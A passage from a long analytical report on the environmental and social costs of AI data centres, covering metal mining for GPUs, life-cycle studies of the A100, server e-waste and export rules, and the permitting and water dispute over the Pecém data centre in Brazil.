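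The A100 gives a rough lower limit for data centres' use of tin and gold. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) uses sales data showing that Nvidia sold more than a million AI cards in each quarter of 2025. Four million A100s would contain 170 kg of gold and 81 tonnes of tin, about 0.03% of the tin mined in a year. Servers contain other circuit boards, but even 20 times as much tin would be less than 1% of annual mining. Tantalum is harder to judge because there is no widely accepted figure for data centres' share, though the IEA includes it among the minor metals that high-tech industries, including AI servers, depend on.

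Gallium is the exception, because its market is so small that data centres could take a noticeable share of it. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) says China refines 95% of gallium. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023 and, according to the IMF, has since added controls on tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, indium and molybdenum. These controls threaten supply, but higher demand for gallium leads to little extra mining, because refiners extract it from material that aluminium and zinc producers already process.

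### Assigning part of a mine's damage

An analyst who wants to give data centres a fair share of a mine's damage can use a simple formula:

Data centres' share = *D* × *v* × (*q* / *Q*)

*D* is the total damage, *v* is the portion assigned to one metal, *q* is the amount of that metal that data centres bought, and *Q* is the amount the mine sold. If the damage is a lake of polluted water, *D* might be its volume.

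Choosing *v* is partly a matter of judgement, because many mines produce more than one metal. Suppose a Congolese mine sells ten tonnes of copper at $10,000 a tonne for every tonne of cobalt at $40,000. Cobalt is then 9% of the output by weight and 29% by value. If data centres bought 0.5% of the cobalt, those purchases would account for 0.05% of the damage if damage is divided by weight and 0.14% if by value.

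The ratio *q*/*Q* is usually unknown because smelters blend material from many mines, wire and component makers buy from several smelters, and server companies seldom publish their whole supply chain. Analysts therefore use world averages, assuming that a data centre's copper comes from every mine in proportion to that mine's output. These averages are reasonable for a first estimate, but they cannot show whether a particular server depends on a particular mine.

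The damage caused by extra demand also differs from an average share of mining's damage. The IEA expects existing and planned copper mines to supply about 25% less than the world will need in 2035. In such a shortage, another buyer can help to justify a new mine or an expansion, which may do more damage than average if the best sites are already in use.

### Northern Chile: copper, lithium and groundwater

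The Salar de Atacama is a salt flat in one of the driest places on Earth. Brine fills the ground under its centre, and fresh groundwater from the mountains rises at its edges, where it feeds lagoons and the wells of Indigenous communities. Copper mines have pumped the fresh water, and lithium companies pump the brine.

BHP's Escondida, the world's largest copper mine, drew fresh water from the Monturaqui aquifer at the southern end of the basin until the end of 2019, when it switched to desalinated seawater. The Chilean state sued Escondida, a second copper mine and the lithium producer Albemarle in 2022 over damage to the aquifer, and the companies later agreed to a settlement of about $47 million. Rain refills the aquifer very slowly, so the water table does not recover quickly after pumping ends.

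Lithium producers in Chile's Salar de Atacama pump brine into shallow ponds and let the sun evaporate the water for a year or more. Each tonne of lithium carbonate takes roughly two million litres of brine. University of Chile researchers using satellite radar reported in 2024 that the part of the salt flat where the companies pump is sinking one to two centimetres a year. Jorge Gutiérrez and colleagues found in 2022 that two of the three flamingo species there had declined by 10% and 12% over 11 years, and linked the declines to lithium mining.

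The same year, however, Brendan Moran and colleagues found that lithium producers accounted for less than a tenth of the basin's freshwater use, and that brine pumping did not match changes in the lagoons. Drought and other users' freshwater pumping mattered more. The carmaker BMW and the chemical company BASF, which both have an interest in lithium, funded the work. The findings can all be true, because brine pumping can lower the ground under the salt flat while freshwater pumping does more harm to the wells and lagoons at its edge.

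Data centres are linked to this basin mainly through copper. Chilean copper mines take in roughly 100,000 litres of new water for each tonne they produce, more than a third of it from the sea. If Chile supplied a quarter of data centres' copper in 2030, in line with its share of world mining, producing it would take about 13 billion litres, as much as 16 facilities like the example withdraw in a year. Producing the lithium for the example facility's batteries would take about 22 million litres of brine, roughly the volume of water the site withdraws in ten days.

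### The Democratic Republic of Congo: cobalt and tantalum

About three-quarters of the world's cobalt comes from the south-east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, mostly from large copper mines that produce it as a by-product. Trucks and crushers spread dust containing metals. Processing plants dissolve the ore in sulphuric acid, and if their waste ponds leak, the acid can carry metals into rivers. Thousands of people also dig cobalt by hand in tunnels that can collapse, and investigators have repeatedly found children working at such sites.

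In Kasulo, a neighbourhood of Kolwezi, people had dug mines among the houses. In 2018, Célestin Banza Lubaba Nkulu and colleagues reported that residents had much higher levels of cobalt in their blood and urine than people in a nearby area, with the highest levels in children. A 2020 study in Lubumbashi by Daan Van Brusselen and colleagues compared 138 newborns with visible birth defects to 108 without. The odds of a defect were 5.5 times as high if the father worked in a mining-related job. The confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 25, so the study supports a link but does not reliably estimate its size.

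The Democratic Republic of Congo has limited cobalt exports since 2025, first with a ban and then with quotas. The IEA expects the quotas to widen the world's projected cobalt shortfall from just over 15% to more than 25%. Higher prices can draw more people into mining cobalt by hand and encourage battery makers to do without it.

Tantalum comes from coltan, an ore that miners dig by hand in eastern DRC. The rebel group M23 captured Rubaya, one of the most important coltan areas, in 2024. United Nations investigators estimated that the group was raising about $800,000 a month by taxing the trade. They also found that at least 150 tonnes of coltan had crossed illegally into Rwanda, where traders mixed it with local ore. After mixing, the labels on the sacks no longer show where the ore came from, and a capacitor maker may buy metal from a smelter without knowing that some of the money reached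 an armed group.

Makers of phones, cars, aircraft and medical devices also buy these minerals, so a boycott by data centre companies alone would leave the rebels with other customers. The largest data centre companies could still press their suppliers to name the smelters they use and the mines that supply them.

### Indonesia: tin and nickel

Much of Indonesia's tin comes from the islands of Bangka and Belitung, off Sumatra. On land, miners clear the trees and topsoil and wash the sand underneath, leaving open pits that fill with water. Offshore, dredgers and small floating rigs suck up the seabed, separate the heavy tin ore and release the rest. The silt settles on coral and seagrass, and fishermen have to travel farther for their catch.

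Prosecutors in a corruption case over the state tin company, PT Timah, called the forestry expert Bambang Hero Saharjo to estimate the damage. He counted about 170,000 hectares of mined land, including 75,000 within state forest areas, and valued the damage at 271 trillion rupiah, or about $17 billion. The valuation depends on contested assumptions about the value of lost forest and the cost of restoring it, but the area is easier to check from satellite images.

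Nickel mining has spread quickly on Sulawesi and Halmahera. The ore lies close to the surface, so companies clear large areas of forest, and heavy rain washes the exposed soil into rivers and the sea. The advocacy group Climate Rights International reported in 2024 that companies had cleared at least 5,331 hectares of forest inside nickel concessions on Halmahera.

Four million A100 GPUs would contain 44 tonnes of nickel, while Indonesia mines more than two million tonnes a year. Its nickel mines are expanding mainly to meet demand for stainless steel and car batteries. Servers have a clearer link to Indonesian tin, which is used in solder, but they account for a small share of a market that supplies nearly every electronics maker.

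### A life-cycle study of one AI processor

A life-cycle assessment adds up a product's environmental effects from mining to disposal. In *More than Carbon*, Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) assessed the A100 this way, covering 16 kinds of effect. They took apart broken cards from cloud companies and weighed and measured the parts, dissolving the packaging in hot sulphuric acid to reach some of the silicon. A laboratory ground up each group of parts, burned off the plastic, dissolved the residue in acid and identified the elements from the light they emit when heated. The researchers then matched each part to commercial databases of industrial processes.

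The study covers the card's manufacture, air freight, three years of use at full power and legal disposal. It leaves out the rest of the server, the building, cooling and illegal dumping. Making one card and its materials emits about 128 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent, a measure that combines greenhouse gases. The chip and its memory account for 82% of these emissions.

For the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 on A100 GPUs in Iowa, electricity accounts for 97% of the climate effect, but manufacturing accounts for 94.5% of the cancer-related toxicity and 71% of the depletion of minerals and metals. The copper heat sink causes 91% of the cancer-related toxicity from manufacturing and 80% of the metal depletion, so both results largely reflect copper mining and smelting.

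To judge the size of each effect, the researchers compared it with an equal share per person of what the planet can sustain in a year. Training GPT-4 used the annual climate allowance of 11,522 people, the cancer-toxicity allowance of 708 and the metals allowance of 678. Electricity was therefore the larger problem in Iowa, although a cleaner grid would narrow the gap.

The toxicity result also does not show who is harmed. It estimates additional cases of disease across the whole world population, and most of the underlying data are not specific to any site, so it cannot be used to link a card to the wells near the Salar de Atacama or to children in Kasulo. As Falk and colleagues point out, the result does not distinguish severe harm to a few people from slight harm to a million.

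Using measured data on metals instead of standard data changed the card's carbon estimate by less than 2% but raised its estimated metal depletion by 33%. The carbon estimate is also uncertain, because using a different database changed the chip's result by around 50%.

Other studies give less independent support than their number suggests. *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2026 by ADEME, the French environment agency, covers eight cards and finds 60 to 150 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent for each. ADEME also supported the A100 study, and its report repeats the finding of a 33% difference. Morand and colleagues estimate the effects of 174 Nvidia cards released between 2013 and 2024, but their model assigns every card the same base amount of metal depletion, based on the A100, and makes only small additions for the chip and memory. Their finding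 that metal depletion per card has stayed nearly constant therefore follows mostly from that assumption.

Morand and colleagues estimate that the cards Nvidia sold from October 2023 to September 2024, about 3.1 million, used up as much of the world's metal resources as the sustainable allowance of 591,000 people. If each card contained as much copper as an A100, together they would contain about 4,200 tonnes, less than 1% of the copper the IEA expects data centres to need in 2030. The researchers could not estimate toxicity, water use or disposal because good open data do not exist.

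Manufacturers know what their products contain, but their published assessments cover only greenhouse gases. Examples are NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* and *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, a 2025 study by Schneider, Xu and colleagues at Google.

*From FLOPs to Footprints* estimates that training GPT-4 would use up 5,029 A100 GPUs if each lasted a year, and that together they would contain about seven tonnes of toxic material. Copper makes up 6.9 tonnes of that. It counts as toxic because mining and smelting it can release harmful dust and waste, but the copper in a heat sink is the same metal used in household wiring. The other toxic elements, mostly nickel and chromium, come to about 95 kg.

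### How long servers last

If a GPU lasts one year instead of three, operators need three times as many GPUs for the same work, and the damage from making them triples. *From FLOPs to Footprints* gives one to three years as a realistic lifespan, based partly on an anonymous Google engineer, failures at Meta and a study of an American supercomputer whose 18,688 GPUs typically failed after about 2.8 years.

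The evidence for such short lives is weak. Engineers traced many of the supercomputer's failures to a small component that corroded, a fault that need not affect other models. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, and attributed 58.7% of them to the GPUs or their memory. Even if each of these faults had destroyed a GPU, about 10% of the GPUs would fail in a year and most would last three years. Large cloud companies generally spread the cost of servers over five or six years in their accounts.

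Operators also replace working cards to make room for more efficient ones. An old card can do lighter work, in the same company or for a new owner. It is worth little as scrap. At $10 a kilogram for copper and $130 a gram for gold, an A100 contains about $14 of copper and $6 of gold, while a new one cost around $10,000. Selling a used card brings in more than scrapping it, as long as someone will pay a few hundred dollars for it.

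### From resale to shredding and open fires

Retired servers usually go to a specialist company that wipes or destroys the data, tests the parts and sells what works. Microsoft reported that it reused or recycled 90.9% of its servers and components in 2024. That figure combines reuse, which avoids making a new part, with recycling, which recovers only some of the material.

Many operators shred hard drives to prevent data leaks. Shredding breaks the drives' magnets into small pieces that stick to scrap steel, so the rare earths in them are usually lost. Smelters are good at recovering copper, gold and silver from circuit boards, but tantalum and gallium mostly end up in the waste slag. Recycled electronic waste meets only about 1% of world demand for rare earths.

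In informal workshops, workers burn cables to remove the plastic from the copper and soak circuit boards in acid to extract gold. The fires release dioxins and lead, and the used acid drains into soil and water. In 2019 campaign groups tested eggs from hens near the Agbogbloshie scrapyard in Accra, Ghana, and found that eating one egg would expose an adult to 220 times the European daily limit for chlorinated dioxins. Most of the waste there came from households and local businesses, and nobody has measured how much came from data centres.

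### How much waste, and how much of it from AI servers

The world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, or 7.8 kg per person, according to UNITAR and ITU's *The Global E-Waste Monitor 2024* (2024), a United Nations report. Only 22.3% was documented as recycled. Since 2010, the waste had grown by an average of 2.3 million tonnes a year and documented recycling by only 0.5 million. The UN forecasts 82 million tonnes of waste and a recycling rate of 20% in 2030, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *E-waste from Trashed Electric Devices is Piling Up, UN Says*.

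The documented recycling rate for e-waste was 42.8% in Europe and less than 1% in Africa, according to Embedded Artistry's *The Global E-Waste Monitor 2024 Report*. The African figure excludes informal workshops, which handle a great deal of material.

Kenya generated about 56,000 tonnes of e-waste in 2025, almost three-quarters of it from households, according to the E-Waste Monitor site, which publishes the UN's national studies. An eight-GPU server weighs about 130 kg, so the example facility's 9,800 servers would weigh nearly 1,300 tonnes. Replacing them every five years would produce about 255 tonnes of waste a year, or 0.5% of Kenya's total. Kenya could manage that amount fairly easily if the operator had to collect it, because it would all come from one known address.

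In the best-known forecast, published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024, Peng Wang and colleagues estimated that AI servers could generate between 0.4 and 2.5 million tonnes of waste in 2030. The upper figure, which would be 3% of the world's electronic waste, looks too high. Nvidia sold about four million AI cards in 2025, enough to fill about 500,000 servers weighing 65,000 tonnes in total. Even if owners discarded all of them in 2030, the waste would be only a sixth of the lower estimate. Other companies' chips, networking equipment and rising sales would add to that, but reaching 2.5 million tonnes would require nearly 40 times as many servers.

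Wang and colleagues also estimated that longer use, repair and better recycling could cut the waste by 16% to 86%, depending on how many of these measures companies adopt.

### What export rules have changed since 2025

About 5.1 million tonnes of electronic waste crossed borders in 2022, and the UN estimated that some 3.3 million tonnes of it went from rich countries to poorer ones without proper controls. Until the end of 2024, the Basel Convention, the main treaty on this trade, required exporters to get the receiving country's consent only for hazardous electronic waste, so traders could avoid the rule by describing a shipment as non-hazardous. Since 1 January 2025, the requirement has covered all electronic waste. On the same date, the European Union banned exports of electronic waste to countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

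The rules on e-waste shipments do not cover working equipment sold for reuse. Traders can legally ship servers they have tested and packed carefully, which can give a university in Nairobi cheap computing. Shipping broken servers under the same label is illegal, but customs officers can seldom test what is inside. Tests on used devices imported into Lagos in 2015 and 2016 found that at least 19% did not work.

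The United States has not ratified the Basel Convention. The Basel Action Network, a campaign group, reported in October 2025 that ten American companies had sent more than 10,000 containers of suspected electronic waste to Asia in about two years, many of them to Malaysia. Malaysia announced a complete ban on electronic-waste imports in February 2026.

The consent rule also applies to waste leaving poorer countries. Few of these countries have smelters that can safely recover gold and palladium from circuit boards, so responsible recyclers send boards to plants in countries such as Belgium or Japan. A recycler in Nairobi must now get written consent from Kenya, the receiving country and every country the boards pass through. Approval can take months, while informal buyers pay cash the same day.

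## How projects are approved, and what residents are told

Separate agencies decide on a data centre's land, water, power line and buildings, and each usually looks only at its own part. Often no one is responsible for assessing the effects of the whole project, or the combined effects of several data centres.

### From the land to the operating licence

A developer normally starts by buying land, or an option to buy it at an agreed price if it gets the permits. The buyer is often a subsidiary whose name the neighbours don't recognise. The municipality then checks the zoning. On industrial land there may be little to check, and regulators may accept an earlier environmental study of the whole zone in place of a new one. The consultants who wrote that study may have assumed the zone would hold warehouses or steelworks.

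The developer also needs water, from a utility or from wells. Agencies commonly have a quick procedure for small requests, which relies on the applicant's own statement that the source can sustain the withdrawal. If an agency used this procedure for any request below 150,000 litres a day, ten neighbouring sites requesting 144,000 litres each could together take 1.44 million litres a day without anyone having studied the aquifer.

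For the grid agreement, the utility calculates whether its lines and substations can carry the load, but it does not normally work out how much coal or gas power stations will burn to supply it. That fuel use is assessed in the power stations' permits, if at all. The wind farms that will supply the Pecém data centre in Ceará are partly in the neighbouring state of Piauí, according to fDi Intelligence's *TikTok's massive data centre in Brazil raises concerns* (2026), so the data centre's own review does not cover the people living beside those turbines.

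The environmental regulator decides whether the project needs an environmental impact assessment, a study of its likely effects that must be completed before the permit is issued. The test is usually a threshold in hectares, floor area or tonnes of stored fuel, because officials wrote the rules for factories, housing estates and fuel depots. A data centre that uses a lot of electricity can fall below an area threshold because it takes up little space. A developer can also stay below a threshold by applying for one phase at a time.

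Residents have to notice the application quickly. In Chile they have ten working days to ask for a public comment period on a short-form application. In India opponents have 30 days to appeal a clearance, and the environmental court can add up to 60 more.

Brazil issues three licences: a preliminary licence for the site and design, an installation licence for construction, and an operating licence. Developers have spent most of the construction money by the time they apply for the operating licence, so refusing it would leave a finished building without permission to operate.

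### Declaration or full study: Chile and India

When Google's subsidiary applied in Cerrillos, Chilean law required a developer to carry out a full study if the project would cause any of six effects, including a risk to health, significant harm to water or soil, and the resettlement of communities. Otherwise a declaration was enough.

| | Declaration | Full study |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must do | Show that none of the six effects will occur | Predict the effects and propose ways to reduce or offset them |
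| Time for review | 60 working days, plus up to 30 | 120 working days, plus up to 60 |
| Public comments | On request only, for 20 working days | Always, for 60 working days |
| Other approved projects nearby | No baseline study to include them | Included in the baseline, even if not yet running |

The rule on other projects matters most for combined effects. A declaration can describe a data centre almost as if it were the only new project using its aquifer. The Cerrillos permit failed in court because the declaration had not ruled out harm to the groundwater.

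Data centres are not on Chile's list of projects that need environmental review. They have usually come under review because of something else on the site, such as a high-voltage line or a store of at least 80 tonnes of flammable fuel. That much diesel would last the 100 MW example facility less than four hours. Chilean campaigners say that a later amendment raised the fuel threshold to 1,000 tonnes. If so, the facility could store a full day's diesel, about 530 tonnes, without triggering a review because of its fuel. Under both versions of the rules, the amount of water a data centre uses does not determine whether it needs a review.

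Chilean law forbids developers from deliberately splitting a project to avoid review or to qualify for a declaration. The ban does not apply to developers who can show that they will build in stages, which is how nearly every large data centre is built.

India's main environmental clearance rules, from 2006, have no heading for data centres either, so data centres count as building projects. Buildings with less than 20,000 square metres of floor space need no clearance. Those from 20,000 to 150,000 square metres need a clearance but no full study. Larger buildings, and any development of 50 hectares or more, need both. None of these categories requires a public hearing.

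The Pecém data centre, with two buildings on about 70 hectares, would need a full study in India. If the developer applied for the two buildings separately, each on 35 hectares with just over 70,000 square metres of floor space, neither would need one. At Visakhapatnam, the state authority cleared the Google project's three sites in two rounds, although the companies had announced a single investment. Human Rights Forum disputes the state reviewers' authority to decide on the third site.

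### Pecém: the licence

Pecém is an industrial and port complex on the coast west of Fortaleza, the capital of Ceará. In May 2024, the wind-power company Casa dos Ventos said it intended to build a data centre in the complex's export-processing zone, according to the law article *Data centers no Ceará* (2025). Omnia, owned by the investment firm Patria, is building it for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The plans call for 300 MW, 120 diesel generators and wells for cooling. ByteDance has contracted all of the initial 200 MW of computing capacity, according to Diário do Nordeste's *Omnia segue cronograma de Data Center do TikTok no Ceará* (2026).

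The state environmental agency, Semace, accepted a Simplified Environmental Report instead of a full impact study. According to Folha de São Paulo's *FUNAI requests suspension of TikTok data centre licence* (2025), the agency argued that the rules have no specific category for data-processing complexes, and it saw no need for a separate study of the effects on the neighbourhood. Semace has since added that the area already had a full study, prepared for a planned hydrogen hub.

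The lack of a data-centre category is a weak reason not to require an environmental study, because Brazil's constitution requires one in advance for any work that could cause significant environmental damage, whether or not a list names it. The 1986 national list includes power stations above 10 MW. Emergency generators able to power this site would have many times that capacity, though regulators do not usually treat them as a power station.

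The hydrogen study is a better reason, because it covers the same dunes and groundwater. But a study of hydrogen plants would not include 120 diesel engines, rows of fans and wells for cooling servers unless someone had added them.

The licence also covers only part of what the investors plan. In *A grande caixa preta da campanha eleitoral do Ceará* (2026), the newspaper columnist Paulo Linhares cites a filing to Brazil's competition authority that describes five data centres to be completed by 2032. Linhares puts their eventual demand at up to 1 GW, about two-thirds of the 1.5 GW the state now uses. An anonymous source in Diário do Nordeste's *Além do TikTok* (2026) says a second campus, worth 350 billion reais, is planned nearby. According to the headline of Giannotti (2026), *Novos data centers no Ceará consumirão mais energia que todo o estado*, the new data centres will use more electricity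 than all of Ceará. A simplified report on the first 300 MW cannot show the combined effects of these projects.

### Pecém: four figures for the water

The dispute over water involves four daily volumes. The lowest and highest come from Nogueira, Aguiar and Nogueira (2026), in *Responsabilidade empresarial e proteção dos direitos humanos nas cadeias de valor*. The company's current figure comes from fDi Intelligence, and the prosecutors' figure comes from dos Santos Filho.

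| Litres a day | Origin | Litres per kWh, if 300 MW of computing ran constantly | People supplied at 100 litres a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19,700 | Developer's initial declaration | 0.003 | 197 |
| Below 30,000 | Omnia, at maximum demand | Below about 0.004 | Below 300 |
| 88,000 | Federal prosecutors' technical report | 0.012 | 880 |
| 144,000 | State authorisation to pump | 0.020 | 1,440 |

The authorisation is 7.3 times the initial figure. Casa dos Ventos told Intercept Brasil (*Ceará authorises TikTok data centre to use seven times more water*, 2025) that the larger volume is the most the wells may supply, not the expected use, and that it had requested two permits to have a backup. A complete spare set of wells would explain only a doubling, so most of the difference must be margin.

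The state's water secretariat granted the request based on the applicant's own declaration that the source could meet it. The secretariat said the developer was responsible because the project counted as low impact. Semace described the volume as a regulatory quota that the company did not have to use in full. It added that the agencies "may have understood" the higher figure as a safety margin, which suggests that they had not agreed on a number.

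The state's water management company calls the area a dune region with good water availability and high rainfall. Intercept Brasil points out that Caucaia, the municipality where the site lies, has declared a drought emergency in 16 of the past 21 years. Both can be true because Caucaia stretches from a fairly wet coast into a dry interior.

By the usual efficiency measure the data centre does very well on any of the four figures. With 300 MW of computing equipment running constantly, 88,000 litres a day works out as:

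88,000 ÷ (300,000 kW × 24 hours) = 0.012 litres per kWh

If only the initial 200 MW were running, at 70% of capacity, the same water use would come to 0.026 litres per kilowatt-hour, still about half the 0.05 that Brazil's Redata tax regime allows. But the effect on the villagers' wells depends on how much water the project uses relative to the aquifer, which this ratio doesn't measure.

The volume looks small compared with the rainfall. If 1,200 millimetres of rain fall on the dunes in a year and a tenth soaks in, 27 hectares of dune, less than half the area of the site, would replace 88,000 litres a day. Replacing that volume in a drought year would take a larger area, but the pumping is unlikely to drain the aquifer as a whole.

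A household well close to the pumps is another matter. Hydrologists estimate how far the water level falls there with a standard approximation:

*s* = *Q* / (4π × *T*) × ln(2.25 × *T* × *t* / (*r*² × *S*))

Here *s* is the fall in the water level, *Q* the daily pumping, *t* the number of days, *r* the distance to the well, *S* the share of the ground's volume that drains, and *T* a measure of how easily water moves through the aquifer. If a tenth of the ground's volume drains and no rain refills the aquifer, pumping 88,000 litres a day for ten years lowers the water level in a well 500 metres away by 15 centimetres when *T* is 200 square metres a day, and by 66 centimetres when *T* is 20. Pumping the authorised 144,000 litres a day lowers it by 24 centimetres and 1.1 metres respectively.

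Rain would make all of these smaller. Even so, a hand-dug well with a metre of water in the dry season could easily survive the best case but fail in the worst. The effects add up, so five data centres pumping side by side would lower the water level five times as far as one would.

The effect of pumping groundwater at Pecém depends largely on the aquifer's transmissivity (*T*) and storativity (*S*). Engineers can measure both by pumping one well steadily and recording how fast the water level drops in others. Omnia says that independent hydrogeological studies show no harm to neighbouring communities. The prosecutors want pumping tests to check the model.

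### Pecém: the Anacé and the lawsuit

The Anacé are an Indigenous people whose traditional lands lie in Caucaia and the neighbouring municipality of São Gonçalo do Amarante (Levi, 2026, *Povo Anacé denuncia violações de direitos com instalação de data center*). They have waited more than two decades for the government to finish marking out their territory. The Cauípe river runs through it, and the data centre is two kilometres from the Cauípe lagoon, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the dispute, *Brazil*.

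Their claim rests on Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, which Brazil has ratified. The convention requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples, through their own institutions and in good faith, when considering decisions that may affect them directly. Consultation must aim for agreement, but the convention does not give Indigenous peoples a general veto. The Anacé have written a protocol for how the state should consult them, and Nogueira and colleagues say that the licensing process ignored it. Because the duty to consult falls on the state, Omnia cannot fulfil it by holding its own meetings.

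In late August 2025 the Anacé complained to the federal authorities (Rest of World, *Indigenous group in Brazil takes TikTok to court over planned data center*, 2025). In December FUNAI, the federal agency for Indigenous peoples, asked Semace to suspend the installation licence because nobody had consulted the Anacé. The companies replied that the licensing complied strictly with the law. Construction began in January 2026.

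In July a mission from the National Human Rights Council, a federal body, heard from three Anacé communities, according to Brasil de Fato's *Missão do Conselho Nacional dos Direitos Humanos investiga impactos socioambientais e territoriais* (2026). One of them, Taba dos Anacé, is a reserve for families who had already moved to make way for an oil refinery at Pecém that Petrobras later cancelled.

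On 10 September 2026 the federal prosecution service and the federal public defender's office announced a lawsuit asking a court to bar Semace from issuing the operating licence until a full impact study, the pumping tests, and free, prior and informed consultation of the Anacé have taken place. They also ask for monitoring of water, noise and the electricity system. The suit named Omnia and Semace, and the state of Ceará and the municipality of Caucaia became defendants after the judge's first order, according to Diário do Nordeste's *MPF e DPU protocolam na Justiça ação contra data center do TikTok* (2026).

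The suit would stop the site from operating but would not stop construction, although some headlines, such as *MPF e DPU pedem paralisação de mega data center do TikTok* (Monteiro, 2026), describe it as an attempt to halt the project. *Entidades pedem paralisação imediata das obras do data center do TikTok* (Fischer, 2026) reports that four civil-society groups asked for construction to stop immediately.

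Omnia's director for Ceará, Wellyson Costa, described the demands as additional requests that concern only the operating phase, and expected no delay to the planned start in July 2027. Semace said in September that it had not yet received formal notice of the suit, and it maintains that the licensing was sufficient.

By mid-September the structure of the first building was complete. *Financiamento bilionário de data center do TikTok no CE atrasa* (Ximenes, 2026) reports that Omnia was still building quickly in early December. By then the press had reported no ruling on the prosecutors' request. The longer the court takes, the less a full study can achieve. It could still lead to lower pumping limits, quieter fans or a different water source, but it could no longer change the site. Consultation would also come late, since the Anacé would be giving their view on a building that already exists.

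### Uruguay's figures and the reasons for secrecy

People at Pecém could at least argue over published water volumes, but people in Uruguay had no figures for Google's Canelones site until Daniel Pena won his lawsuit. Uruguay's access-to-information law protects commercial information, but it bars officials from withholding anything relevant to preventing human-rights violations. Pena probably relied on that exception because the constitution makes access to drinking water a fundamental human right.

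Because the figure of 7.6 million litres a day had been disclosed, protesters could cite it during the drought, and Masley was later able to use it to argue that the project was small. The disclosure was at most one cause of the redesign, since the drought also put pressure on Google.

The Escazú Agreement, a regional treaty in force since 2021, requires member states, including Uruguay, Chile and Mexico, to justify any refusal to release environmental information. Brazil had signed but not ratified it when Semace licensed Pecém. Neither the treaty nor a lawsuit like Pena's helps much if the state never collected the information.

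Many developers also use confidentiality agreements, in which officials, utilities or landowners promise not to reveal the details of a project. Companies give several reasons for them:

- Sellers raise their prices when they learn that a company as rich as Google is buying.
- Rivals could work out a company's planned capacity from its requests for water and power.
- A tenant may not want its landlord to name it before it has signed.
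- Floor plans and cable routes could help an attacker.

Concern about land prices justifies secrecy only until the sale is complete. Security is a reason to withhold floor plans, but not daily water use. Rivals can learn something from water figures. If they know that a site will evaporate 1.1 billion litres a year, at a typical 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, they can calculate that its computers will average about 70 MW. But companies regularly announce their megawatts in press releases, so disclosing water use would reveal little more.

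Secrecy mostly makes residents lose time. If they do not know who is behind a project, they cannot look up how the same company behaved elsewhere. In Cerrillos, for example, the applicant's name was Inversiones y Servicios Dataluna, which did not identify the company responsible. A ten-day deadline for comments can also pass before residents learn of the project.

At Pecém the applicant, the builder and the user are three different companies. In May 2025 the Pulitzer Center's *Draining Cities Dry* reported only that TikTok was said to be planning a site in Brazil. TikTok announced the investment in December, more than three months after the Anacé complained about the permit. It did not respond when invited to comment on the site's effects, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TikTok did not respond about the impacts of its data centre*. It has since told fDi Intelligence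 that the site will serve only its app, for users outside Brazil, and will not train AI.

### What protest has changed

The disputes have had the clearest results in Chile and Uruguay, where Google gave up evaporative cooling at both sites and shrank the one in Canelones. In Cerrillos, more than five years passed between the first application and Google's decision to start again. None of the large projects in these disputes has been cancelled outright.

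Elsewhere construction has continued, including at Visakhapatnam, where the environmental court has yet to decide the appeal over Adavivaram. At Pecém, the Anacé's complaint, FUNAI's request and the prosecutors' suit had not stopped construction.

Financing has been a bigger obstacle there than protest. Ximenes, citing Bloomberg, reports that banks had hoped to complete a $1.2 billion loan to Omnia in November but paused when the United States announced that Brazilian companies would need licences to buy advanced chips. The prosecutors' suit had been public for two months by then, but it is not among the reasons given for the delay. ByteDance may avoid the restriction by using cheaper chips, which are exempt.

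Two things set the successful campaigns in Cerrillos and Canelones apart. Residents objected mainly to water use, which Google could address by choosing a different cooling plant, and the extra electricity this plant uses costs little compared with the site itself. Google also made the change before it had built anything. The Anacé are asking for consultation and a full study, which different equipment can't provide, and the site in their case already has a low-water design.

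This record probably misses some effects of protest. A company that drops a site before filing any papers leaves no filings for journalists to find, and companies that change their plans seldom credit campaigners. Officials may also refuse projects quietly. Johor's state government said in late 2024 that it had turned down nearly 30% of data-centre applications in about five months, to protect local resources.

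In November 2026, state prosecutors in São Paulo set up a team meant to follow data centre projects from the planning stage, according to *MPSP estabelece recomendações ambientais para data centers até janeiro* (Jerônymo, 2026). By January they are due to publish recommendations for new sites and name the agencies that should supervise them more directly. The neighbouring state of Minas Gerais still has no specific rules for AI data centres, according to *Sem regulação, avanço de data centers de IA em MG acende alerta* (Brasil de Fato, 2026).

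## Who gains and who bears the cost

Disputes over permits are partly about what a place gets in return for hosting a data centre. Developers promise construction work, permanent jobs, and tax and export income. Governments also cite faster or cheaper computing and control over national data. Many of the gains go to people elsewhere, while people living nearby put up with the dust, the noise and the pressure on their wells.

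### An estimate of 12,560 jobs

The main Brazilian estimate of the jobs comes from *Brasil como Hub de Infraestrutura Digital* (2026), a study by the consulting arm of the Getulio Vargas Foundation (FGV), a university and think tank. It estimates that a 100 MW AI data centre creates about 12,560 jobs during 18 to 36 months of construction and sustains about 1,860 afterwards. According to dos Santos Filho, the study was commissioned by the gas company Norgás and Scala Data Centers, which plans to build an "AI City" in southern Brazil. A Scala vice-president wrote the study's opening chapter.

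FGV used an input–output model, which starts from a table of what each industry buys from the others to produce one real of output. Suppose a developer pays builders 100 reais, the builders spend 40 of it on cement, and the cement makers spend 10 on electricity. The payment has then led to 150 reais of sales. One equation adds up all such chains:

*x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ × *y*

Here *y* is the new spending in each industry, *A* is the table of purchases, *I* is the identity matrix (the matrix version of the number 1) and *x* is the total output. Multiplying each industry's output by its workers per real of output gives the number of jobs.

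FGV applied the model in three steps:

1. It took the site's full cost of 25 billion reais ($5 billion) and removed 20 billion for computing equipment, most of it imported, and 1.4 billion for other imports. That left 3.6 billion reais, about 14% of the total, as spending in Brazil.
2. It cut the 3.6 billion to 1.7 billion, because a large project runs short of suppliers and skilled workers.
3. It multiplied the 1.7 billion by 7.5 jobs per million reais.

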